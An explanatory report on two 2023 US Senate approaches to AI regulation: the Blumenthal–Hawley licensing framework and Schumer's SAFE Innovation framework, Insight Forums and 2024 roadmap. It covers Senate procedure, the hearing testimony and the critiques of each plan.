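# The Blumenthal–Hawley AI licensing framework and Schumer's SAFE Innovation framework: two Senate approaches to regulating AI

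## How the Senate makes law, and what Schumer proposed in June 2023

In 2023 United States senators published two plans for regulating artificial intelligence. In June Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate's majority, published a set of principles called the SAFE Innovation framework and said he would bring in experts to help senators turn them into legislation. In September Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a one-page blueprint for a law that would require some AI developers to get a licence from a new regulator. Neither plan became law, and three years later Congress was still far from setting safeguards for AI (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). In a letter published in November 2026, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told the two candidates for party leader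 that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

### From a proposal to a law

Both plans were frameworks, which describe what a law should do but have no standing in Senate procedure. A bill is the text of the proposed law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, usually after working on the wording with Congress's nonpartisan lawyers. The bill then has until the end of that two-year Congress to pass. Much of the difficulty in regulating AI is in the wording (which systems a rule covers, who counts as a developer, what the penalty is), and a framework can leave all of that for later.

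A new bill normally goes to the committee that handles its subject. The chair, who always comes from the majority party, decides which bills the committee will work on, and most get no attention. The ranking member leads the committee's minority party members and does not control the agenda, though chairs and ranking members often work closely together. A committee can hold a hearing to question witnesses, but a bill advances through a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full Senate. A subcommittee, a smaller panel within the committee, can hold hearings and, if the committee lets it, work on a bill's text, but it cannot send a bill to the Senate. Blumenthal and Hawley were chair and ranking member of a Judiciary subcommittee, so they could call witnesses and publish proposals but needed the full committee to advance a bill.

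The majority leader, a post Schumer held from 2021 until January 2025, has the most control over the next stage. The leader schedules business on the Senate floor. The U.S. Senate's *Majority and Minority Leaders* notes that the leader also speaks first when several senators want to, which allows the leader to offer amendments before anyone else. A leader can therefore bring a bill forward or leave it on the calendar indefinitely, but cannot guarantee that it passes.

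Under Senate rules, a simple majority cannot end debate on a bill. Opponents can therefore filibuster, prolonging debate or threatening to, to prevent a final vote. The Senate can end a filibuster through cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if three-fifths agree, usually 60 senators, further consideration is limited to 30 hours. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. But senators can also filibuster the motion to take up a bill, so a contested bill may need 60 votes twice. Democrats and their independent allies held 51 seats in 2023, so Schumer needed at least nine Republicans. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats won a 56–44 majority in the November 2026 elections. Schumer will therefore need fewer Republicans when he returns as majority leader in January 2027,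 but he will still need some.

The Senate can skip most of these steps by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to set a rule aside, for instance to take up a bill at once, and a single objection defeats the request, according to the Senate's glossary entry on *unanimous consent*. Senators often tell their leader in advance that they will object (a "hold"), and the leader then does not ask. Unanimous consent suits uncontroversial bills, but a law placing general duties on some of the country's richest companies would very likely meet at least one objection.

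After a bill passes the Senate, the House must still pass it in identical words before it goes to the president. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### The first announcement, April 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, had alarmed many legislators. "Something is coming," Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said in March 2023. "We aren't ready." On 13 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2023) first reported that Schumer had been circulating a plan for AI legislation among experts. China's internet regulator had published draft rules on generative AI two days before. Schumer's office called the Chinese move a wake-up call in the press release announcing the plan, Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*.

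The April plan had four "guardrails", labelled Who, Where, How and Protect. Companies would identify who had trained an algorithm and for what audience, disclose where its data came from, and explain how it arrived at its responses. The fourth was vaguer and concerned ethical boundaries and American values. The plan would require companies to let independent experts review and test an AI system before releasing or updating it, and to give users access to the results.

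By mid-May Schumer had convened a bipartisan group of senators, and his staff had met close to 100 executives, scientists and academics, according to Fox News' *Top Senate official warns Congress to 'move quickly' on artificial intelligence legislation* (2023). On 13 June the group held the first of three planned briefings on AI for senators only. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy organisation, wrote to Schumer that month with the youth group Encode Justice to ask for public hearings and the release of the briefing materials. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that they supported Schumer's aim of bipartisan legislation but objected to the secrecy.

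### The SAFE Innovation framework

Schumer presented the SAFE Innovation framework on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Schumer ranked innovation, the fifth principle, above the others, calling it the "North Star" (CSIS, 2023).

Schumer appealed partly to patriotism, listing American inventions and the 590,000 patent applications of 2021 and saying AI could outdo them all. He also argued that innovation needs safety rules because it depends on public trust. If people think that companies are developing AI unsafely, he said, the lack of guardrails will "stifle or even halt innovation altogether". This argument was useful because he needed Republican votes, and it gave senators who cared mainly about American industry a reason to support regulation.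 It is less helpful for judging a rule that would make AI safer but also slow companies down, as a licensing requirement might well do.

Schumer used "security" in two senses. The first was protection against hostile governments, or domestic groups intent on extortion or political upheaval, that might use American advances for their own ends. The second was job security. He expected AI to disrupt low-paid work first and then sales, coding, banking and law. He compared this to globalisation, which he said had made the country richer overall but hollowed out some communities that Congress was too slow to help.

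Accountability covered businesses that harm people by tracking children, aiming products at people with addictions or mental illness, exploiting workers, or showing racial bias in hiring. It also covered copyright, and Schumer said that musicians, writers and other creators should get credit and compensation when someone else uses their work.

Schumer meant the foundations of democracy. His immediate worry was that campaigns in the 2024 election might circulate believable fake footage of their opponents and that chatbots might target millions of individual voters. He also feared that China would set the world's norms for AI if the United States did not.

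Schumer called explainability perhaps the most important principle and one of the hardest technically. He wanted a user who gets an unexpected answer from an AI system to be able to find out where it came from and why the system gave it rather than another. Without this, he argued, Congress might not achieve the other three aims. For example, it is hard to hold a company accountable for a biased decision if nobody can explain how its software reached it. Schumer conceded that even experts often could not explain how AI systems reached their answers.

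### Questions and commitments

Most of the SAFE Innovation framework was an agenda for Congress to work through. The innovation section of Schumer's speech consists largely of four questions: how to balance collaboration and competition among developers, whether and how much the government should intervene through taxes and spending, how to balance private and open AI systems, and how to keep the field open to firms other than the biggest. On accountability, Schumer asked what would stop companies from engaging in various harmful practices but did not propose a safeguard. The one-page summary from Senate Democrats is similar. Its verbs are mostly "support", "address" and "determine", and its explainability section calls for determining what information the government and the public need.

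Schumer said that some uses of AI should be out of bounds but did not name them. The framework's summary calls for AI systems to align with democratic values "at their core" but offers no test for whether they do. The clearest commitment in the speech was on explainability. Schumer said Congress needed to require companies to develop a way of telling users, in simple terms, why a system had produced a particular answer and where the answer came from. But he said companies should not have to reveal their algorithms, because forcing them to expose their intellectual property would stifle innovation and help America's adversaries. The explainability requirement was the one firm duty on developers, and it depended on companies inventing a technique that did not yet exist in any general form.

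Neither the June speech nor the summary includes the April promise of independent testing before release. Schumer did speak of regulating how companies develop, audit and deploy AI, but that is much weaker than requiring them to let outsiders test a product before it reaches the public.

Critics at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, nevertheless thought the plan went too far. R Street's *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking* described a broad regulatory programme behind the talk of humility and innovation, and a move toward "permission slip regulation". The programme was broad, but nothing in the speech would have required a company to get approval before building or releasing anything. "Permission slip regulation" is a much better description of the licensing framework Blumenthal and Hawley proposed three months later.

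### A new process, in "months"

In the second half of the speech, Schumer turned to procedure. He said Congress had a long legislative history to draw on for labour, health care and defence, but almost none for AI. Ordinary hearings, with opening statements and five minutes for each senator to ask about any subject, would not produce the right policies, he argued, and AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. He proposed a series of "AI Insight Forums", starting that autumn, where developers, executives, scientists, advocates, workers and security experts would debate at one table and do "years of work in a matter of months". Senate Democrats' prepared text, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, lists ten topics for the forums, including copyright, the workforce, national security, privacy and liability, and "doomsday scenarios".

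The forums were a good way to educate senators, but there is less reason to think they would speed up legislation. The Congressional Research Service points out that a bill can go forward without any hearing, so hearings do not hold up most bills. Bills would still have to get through markup and meet the 60-vote threshold, and the forums could help with that only if they produced new agreement among senators.

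Schumer said the committees must remain the "key drivers" of AI policy. He named five chairs who would develop proposals with their ranking Republicans: Maria Cantwell (Commerce), Gary Peters (Homeland Security), Amy Klobuchar (Rules), Mark Warner (Intelligence) and Dick Durbin (Judiciary). The week before, he had told the chairs to start looking for common ground with the other party, but in the speech as delivered he added that they would develop proposals "once they hear from our forums", which gave a cautious chair a reason to wait.

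Schumer had set up what became the AI Working Group to lead the effort. Its members were Schumer, Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. The group was evenly split between the parties, which helped in a chamber where most bills need 60 votes, but it was informal and could not mark up a bill or send one to the floor.

After the speech, Schumer declined to set a deadline but said that "months would be the proper timeline", rather than weeks or years. He wanted comprehensive legislation, though he warned that success was not guaranteed and said that solving only some of the problems would still be worthwhile. *Advancing the SAFE Innovation in the AI Age Framework*, written that same week by lawyers and lobbyists at the firm Mintz, raises doubts about the pace, noting that the push for a federal privacy law in the late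 2010s produced many proposals and no statute. It also notes that the European Parliament had approved its version of the EU's AI Act, a comprehensive law, a week before the speech. Schumer said that no foreign effort had captured the world's imagination and that other countries would follow a good American law.

He also asked for help from senators who had already spoken out on AI, naming Michael Bennet, John Thune, Marsha Blackburn, Blumenthal and Hawley. He gave them no defined role, and Blumenthal and Hawley continued their own work in the Judiciary subcommittee.

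## The Blumenthal–Hawley plan to license AI developers

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held three public hearings on AI in 2023, on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September. The two senators published their framework four days before the third. Its central idea was to license developers of advanced AI, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for at the first hearing.

### From the first hearing to the framework

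Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the subcommittee in May that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". Lindsey Graham, the senior Republican on the full Judiciary Committee, compared this to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wanted an agency that could issue and revoke AI licences. Altman agreed, as did Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI systems. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence. Dick Durbin, the committee's chair, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them, according to the hearing transcript,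 the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Altman gave more detail when Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law would define what needed a licence. Altman said that the easiest test was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but that Congress would have to keep changing the figure as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a test of what a model can do, such as help to create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. He wanted to spare start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, he replied that he had in mind systems much more powerful than those of 2023.

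Hawley had little faith in an agency. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they supervise, and he asked the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Blumenthal, a former attorney general of Connecticut, was wary too. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

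Three weeks later Hawley included licensing in his own plan, which his office announced in *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023). Axios reported that its five principles would let individuals sue over harm from AI models, impose stiff fines when models collect sensitive personal data without consent, restrict companies from offering or advertising AI to children, ban both imports of AI technology from China and American help for Chinese AI, and require a licence to create generative AI models. Hawley told Axios that Schumer's interest was encouraging but that "skepticism is merited given his track record" on social media bills.

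The witnesses at the July hearing were Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Blumenthal said there that he had concluded the country needed some kind of regulatory agency (quoted in Godsoe, *US Senate pt. II*). Between them, the two senators now supported a regulator, licences and lawsuits, and the framework included all three.

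### The five pillars

The framework came out on 8 September. Blumenthal called it the first tough, comprehensive blueprint for enforceable AI protections and hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. Senator Blumenthal's office published the text, which has five headings.

Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Because GPT-4 was already on the market, this went further than Altman's proposal, which was aimed at future systems. To get a licence, a company would register information about its models and maintain four programmes: risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and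 the reporting of adverse incidents. Blumenthal and Hawley set no standard for any of the four, so the testing condition could mean months of outside examination or a short internal report, depending on what Congress decided.

The oversight body could audit companies seeking licences. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators, both former attorneys general of their states, suggested considering whether state attorneys general should be able to enforce the rules alongside it. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules to limit the "revolving door" between regulator and industry. The body would also report on AI's development and economic effects, including effects on jobs.

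**Liability.** Companies would be liable, both to the oversight body and in private lawsuits, when their systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other legally recognised harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI. Marcus had said in May that nobody really knew whether it did, and in June the two senators introduced a separate bill on that point alone, described in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (Senator Hawley's office, 2023). Congress would also directly prohibit some harms, namely nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.

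The senators did not say what a person suing an AI developer would have to prove. Under an ordinary negligence rule, a victim must show that the developer was careless, which is hard when the industry has few settled practices for comparison. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), a supportive analysis from an advocacy group, proposed dropping that requirement for developers whose models cause more than $100 million in tangible damage.

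The framework's national security provisions would use export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models, chips and related equipment to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries engaged in gross human rights violations. The Biden administration had begun blocking sales of some high-performance chips to China in October 2022. The framework would extend the restrictions to AI models, which are much easier to move than chips. It left out the ban on Chinese imports that Hawley had proposed in June.

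The framework's transparency rules would require developers to disclose, in simple language, essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users and to companies building on the model. Developers would also have to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model's performance. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to identify deepfakes with watermarks or other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of models that also lists significant incidents and failures that caused harm.

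**Consumers and children.** Some duties would fall on companies that deploy AI, whether or not they built it. In high-risk or consequential situations, they would have to tell people when AI is making decisions about them, particularly adverse ones, and offer a human review. The framework calls these measures "safety brakes", though the phrase more often means a way to shut down a dangerous system. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data. The framework would also place "strict limits" on generative AI involving children, which could mean anything from a minimum age to a near-total ban.

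### One model under both plans

Suppose a company had built a model about as capable as GPT-4 by late 2023 and planned to offer it as a chatbot and to sell access to banks, which would use it to help decide on loans.

Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, the company would register with the oversight body and file information about the model. While its application was pending, it would set up the four programmes, test the model and open itself to an audit. At release, it would disclose information about the training data and known weaknesses, give researchers access, have the chatbot identify itself as AI and mark any deepfakes it could produce. It could not freely transfer the model to a customer in China. If the chatbot later caused serious harm, the company would report the incident, which would appear in the public database, and the victim could sue. A bank that used the model to turn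 down a loan would have to tell the applicant that AI was involved and offer human review.

Schumer's SAFE principles would have required none of this before release. Their one firm duty, to explain particular answers to users, has no equivalent in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, whose disclosures describe a model as a whole. The rejected applicant could learn how accurate the model generally is and have a person review the case, but would not necessarily find out why the model recommended refusal. The licensing framework also does not mention copyright, which the SAFE principles covered. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was much more specific about almost everything else the company would have to do.

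### The September hearing and the undecided questions

The witnesses on 12 September were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Blumenthal told them that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and wanted criticism. He described their work as complementary to that of Schumer, who held his first forum the next day.

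Smith was the strongest supporter. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2025), he called a licensing regime "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios", though not enough to solve every problem. He did not want one agency to handle everything. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, should in his view keep approving drugs and would need to learn how to assess AI for itself. Corporate support had limits. Hawley pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Hawley put at 13, and Smith would not commit to it. When Smith said that he was not asking for trust and that this was the purpose of a licensing obligation, Hawley pointed out that none existed yet.

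Ossoff asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models at a given moment or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith called that one of the critical questions but did not answer it. The framework offers only the word "sophisticated" and the example of GPT-4. The Center for AI Policy wrote that any bill would need specific criteria, which the regulator could adjust over time. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, was also sympathetic but said that lawmakers would first have to define what they meant by safety, responsibility and harm.

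It was also unclear what a company would need the licence for. Ossoff asked whether it would cover training a model, selling access to it or using it. Smith said mostly "a license to deploy", and compared it to the certificate a new Boeing aircraft needs before an airline can fly it. Developers might separately have to tell the regulator when a training run begins and ends. But the Center for AI Policy read the framework as requiring a licence to develop a model, and Hawley's June principles had called for licences to "create" one. If a refusal stops only the release, a company can still train a dangerous model and use it internally, and someone might steal it. Stopping training instead would require the regulator to judge a model before it exists. Hawley and Blumenthal later chose deployment. According to ARI's *Sen Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, their AI Risk Evaluation Act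 of 2025 would bar developers from deploying new models until they met federal requirements.

The senators also did not decide what kind of institution the oversight body would be. The framework calls it "independent" and, in one place, "new", which leaves open whether it would be a separate agency or an office within an existing one. Blumenthal said at the hearing that it could go by many names. The framework also does not specify the body's budget, the penalty for operating without a licence, or whether the federal rules would override state laws.

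John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the subcommittee, doubted that the Senate was ready for such a plan. He said most senators had only a general impression that AI could make life better if it did not make life worse first. He expected "baby steps" and suggested starting with his bill to require companies to tell consumers when content came from AI and who owned the system.

### The case against licensing

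Some critics thought licensing was aimed at the wrong target. In May, Montgomery had argued for regulating AI where it affects people, such as in hiring or elections, rather than regulating the underlying technology. In September, Dally accepted licensing for AI in high-risk sectors but thought regulating the creation of models would fail, because developers could train them in another country and the parameters of even very large models fit on a big USB drive. Hirono had replied to Montgomery that the same general-purpose system can write a joke or produce election disinformation, so its maker cannot assign it to a single category of use. That is a good argument for testing such models before release, but it does not answer Dally's point about development abroad. Smith could offer only coordination among like-minded governments in response to that problem.

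Hartzog worried that the plan might do too little. He counted audits, assessments and certifications among the "half measures" that companies turn into box-checking exercises while keeping the same business model. He wanted outright bans on some practices, including emotion recognition and biometric surveillance in public places. The framework would license facial recognition, so he and the senators disagreed about whether such a product should exist even with proper supervision. He did praise the senators for bringing many different tools to the problem.

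A more common complaint was that licences would protect the largest companies. Marcus warned in May that rules could be so burdensome that "only the big players can do it", and even Altman listed this among the dangers of a new agency. Having OpenAI and Microsoft among the idea's most prominent supporters strengthened the complaint. Defenders of licensing usually reply that a high threshold would catch only a few companies, all of them rich. This is fairly convincing for models like GPT-4, which were so expensive to train that compliance would probably have added little to the cost. But the framework also covered a second group, in which even a small start-up selling facial recognition software would need a licence. The Center for AI Policy suggested a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection. But a fraud detector can wrongly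 freeze someone's bank account, and Blumenthal and Hawley were also concerned with harms of that kind.

Open-source developers could test a model before publishing it but would struggle to report incidents afterwards, because they cannot recall a published model and may never learn who is using it. Dally wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to release models without huge barriers. Smith agreed that licences should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have them, but he gave the example of a cheap open-source model that does only four things well and could help someone create a dangerous virus. A licensing threshold based on capabilities would cover that model where one based on computing power would not, but it would also cover an academic who built it. Smith proposed building safety controls into the data centres where open models run. That would help only when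 people use those data centres, and it would suit Microsoft, which owns many of them.

The last major objection, which Hawley himself raised in May, was that the industry would capture the regulator. The framework has two defences against this. The conflict-of-interest rules would make it harder for officials to go easy on a company that might later hire them. More importantly, enforcement could continue through private lawsuits, and perhaps state attorneys general, even if the oversight body did nothing. Marcus cautioned that litigation can take a decade or more, and Hawley replied that the threat of it is powerful in itself. Neither defence addresses Blumenthal's warning about expertise. If a regulator's staff understand the models less well than the companies' scientists do, even honest staff will have to rely on what the companies tell them.

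## The closed-door Insight Forums and the May 2024 roadmap

Between 13 September and 6 December 2023, Schumer and the other three members of the AI Working Group hosted nine AI Insight Forums. They invited every senator but kept out the public and the press, so the record consists mainly of written statements and what guests said afterwards. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) collects these accounts and lists the attendees.

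| Date (2023) | Subject | Guests | Senators recorded, besides the hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 22 | More than 65, hosts included |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | At least 3 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | No list |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 | No list |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | 11 across both forums that day |
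| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | (as above) |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 | 5 |
| 6 December | Catastrophic risk | 17 | 2 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | 5 |

Attendance fell sharply after the first forum. At the eighth, on catastrophic risk, Miller recorded only Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla besides the hosts. Miller's lists probably miss some senators, and staff came too. But apart from Rounds and Young, the only Republicans listed after September are J.D. Vance of Ohio and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. Low Republican attendance was a serious weakness in a process meant to build agreement between the parties.

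The first forum lasted all day. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to*, report that each guest spoke for three minutes on a topic of their choice before Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. The other senators could not ask questions. Later forums were shorter and looser. At the fourth, sixteen guests shared two hours, and several attendees told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, who ran the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of the time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, said she had no chance to speak again about discrimination in lending.

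About 60% of the guests at the first forum came from prominent technology companies. They included Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Union leaders and civil rights advocates also attended, but the only academic was Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley. The Working Group's list for that day has 31 names, apparently because it includes colleagues who accompanied some guests.

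The later guest lists were more balanced. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Thirteen of the 127 guests at the first seven forums came from unions. The national security forum favoured industry again, with only one union and two civil society groups among its 21 guests.

### What the guests agreed on

At the first forum, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. This settled very little, because a guest could agree while wanting anything from licences to slightly better technical standards. According to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023), Schumer told reporters that some guests had mentioned licensing and testing but "no consensus emerged yet". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed licences,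 as his colleague Christina Montgomery had in May. Some guests wanted a new AI agency, while others preferred existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. Schumer called the agency "one of the biggest questions we have to answer".

John Kennedy, who had urged caution at Blumenthal and Hawley's hearing the day before, told The Washington Times (2023) that senators were not close to agreeing on an overarching framework.

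The sixth forum came closer to agreement. Guests largely accepted that AI legislation had to include privacy rules, though they differed on the details. Many also argued, like Blumenthal and Hawley, that Section 230 should not protect generative AI, and one guest's written statement cited the senators' bill on the subject. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, disagreed. He argued that a chatbot, like a search engine, responds to a user's request with results based on other people's information. Guests also discussed which company to hold liable when one firm supplies the training data, another builds the model and a third sells the application. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said most guests favoured holding liable the company best placed to prevent the harm.

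The eighth forum was less conclusive. Schumer gave each of the seventeen guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their probabilities that very advanced AI would turn out disastrously or well. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, put his p(doom) in the double digits. Stuart Russell, who had testified to Blumenthal and Hawley in July, rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He noticed that the guests who gave a p(doom) of zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. The second hour covered solutions, but some guests wanted more time for them.

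Industry guests pressed for public money, especially at the forums on innovation and national security. Schumer said someone at the first forum had proposed a $32 billion fund. Rumman Chowdhury, another guest, told Roll Call the proposal came from Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The $32 billion figure appeared again in the roadmap eight months later.

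### The dispute over secrecy

Hawley refused to attend the first forum, calling it a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He considered the guests monopolists looking for favourable rules, and he also objected to the closed doors. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on Schumer's leadership team, attended but told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023) that technology billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress could do it in public. She said the Senate already had hearings, where senators can ask tough questions and witnesses sometimes testify under oath.

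Two Republicans who stayed away also criticised the guest list. Lindsey Graham said it was like consulting beer distributors about problems with alcohol. Marco Rubio of Florida was unsurprised that the heads of big companies favoured regulation, because only big companies could afford to deal with regulators, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023).

Schumer replied that senators needed to hear from experts on such a technical subject. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, reports that Schumer compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funded American semiconductor manufacturing. Rounds pointed out that the guests competed with one another and held different views. Young challenged the critics to name someone who was missing. Hawley dismissed the inclusion of guests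 from outside industry as a way to improve appearances.

Rounds and Young had a reasonable answer to the complaint about the guest list, particularly for the later forums. But neither they nor Schumer explained why the public could not watch. The four hosts gave a better reason in the roadmap: they had wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who rarely talk to each other. People tend to speak more openly in private, and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she had expected a "nothingburger" but learned a lot. Still, Blumenthal and Hawley had got Altman and Brad Smith of Microsoft to discuss licensing in detail at public hearings. The Working Group published guests' written statements, so outsiders can read what the guests proposed but not how they responded to disagreement.

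### Whether the two efforts were rivals

Blumenthal did not treat the forums as a rival to the licensing framework, although Hawley's boycott made them look like one. He opened his hearing on 12 September by thanking Schumer, who he said had been "very supportive and interested in what we're doing here", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. This is weak evidence by itself, since a subcommittee chair who will need time on the Senate floor has reason to be polite to the majority leader. But Blumenthal also defended meeting executives privately, telling the Washington Examiner that he had met Smith before the hearing and would learn from any source willing to cooperate.

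The two efforts also drew on many of the same people. Altman, Smith, Russell and Yoshua Bengio all testified to the subcommittee and attended a forum. Even Hawley worked on election security, which Schumer and Rounds both named among the first AI issues Congress should tackle. On the day of the September hearing, he, Amy Klobuchar and two other senators introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated depictions of federal candidates in political advertisements. Schumer promoted Klobuchar's bills at the fifth forum.

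The conflict was more about licensing than about who should lead. Hawley, Warren and Graham, three of the forum's harshest critics, all supported licensing, and Warren and Graham had their own bill for a digital regulator that could issue licences. Rubio disliked both the forum and licensing, arguing that an American licence would not bind companies in China or India and could disadvantage the United States. Young said he had joined the Working Group partly to ensure that Congress did not act "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require". A plan that needed the support of all four members was therefore unlikely to include licences unless the forums changed some minds. Schumer could welcome Blumenthal's work while leading a process that would probably omit licensing, its central idea.

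### What the roadmap recommends

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024. In it, the group's four senators advise Senate committees, which are not required to follow the advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) counted more than 80 recommendations. The roadmap contains no draft legislation, but the senators endorse several existing bills, mostly on research and training.

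Schumer had lowered his ambitions by the time the roadmap came out. After the first forum, he had said he intended to produce a comprehensive plan. Shortly before the roadmap's release, he said, "We're not going to wait to have one huge comprehensive plan", according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). Committees would instead turn parts of the roadmap into separate bills.

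The senators' most specific recommendation is that the government reach spending of "at least $32 billion per year" on non-defence AI innovation as soon as possible, the level that Schmidt's commission had proposed. They also suggest emergency funding to close the gap between that level and current spending. *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024) describes the sum as $32 billion over three years, but the roadmap gives an annual figure and no end date. Defence spending would be additional, and the roadmap gives no figure for it.

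The licensing framework made testing before release a condition of a licence. The Working Group only "encourages" companies to test their systems and not to release any that cannot meet industry standards. It recommends that committees develop an "analytical framework" for deciding when a testing requirement would be justified, which leaves them to decide whether to require testing and of whom.

The senators favour rules that identify risky systems by what they can do, with indirect measures as a stopgap where tests cannot yet measure capabilities well enough. Blumenthal and Hawley had left open how to identify such systems. Altman had recommended a similar approach in May 2023.

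The roadmap includes neither a licensing regime nor a new oversight body. The Working Group says existing consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI. It recommends that committees look for gaps in those laws and ensure that regulators can get the information they need to enforce them. If necessary, regulators could impose "case-by-case requirements" on high-risk uses, including testing and explainability. For the bank in the earlier example, this might mean new rules from a financial regulator, but the company that built the underlying model would not need permission to release it.

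Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to make AI companies liable, whereas the roadmap encourages committees to consider "whether there is a need" for new or clearer standards to hold developers, deployers and users accountable. It does not propose a private right of action or address Section 230, even though Section 230 had dominated the liability discussion at the sixth forum.

The Working Group was firmer on privacy. It supported a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" covering data brokers, consent, security and limits on how much data companies collect. In scope, this went further than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which would have given people control over their data only in AI systems. But the Working Group did not settle whether a privacy law should override state laws or let individuals sue.

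Explainability was the one firm duty on developers in Schumer's 2023 speech, but the roadmap leaves committees to explore "if and when" requiring it might be necessary. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted firm limits on exports, whereas the roadmap recommends working out "when, or if" to control exports of powerful systems. It also raises the more drastic possibility of classifying an AI system, as the government does nuclear secrets, if it would pose a grave enough risk to national security in an adversary's hands.

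### Reception

Industry was mostly pleased with the roadmap. Krishna said IBM would "help bring this roadmap to life", and the Chamber of Commerce found many of its own proposals in it. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, was glad it did not call for a single federal AI agency (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*).

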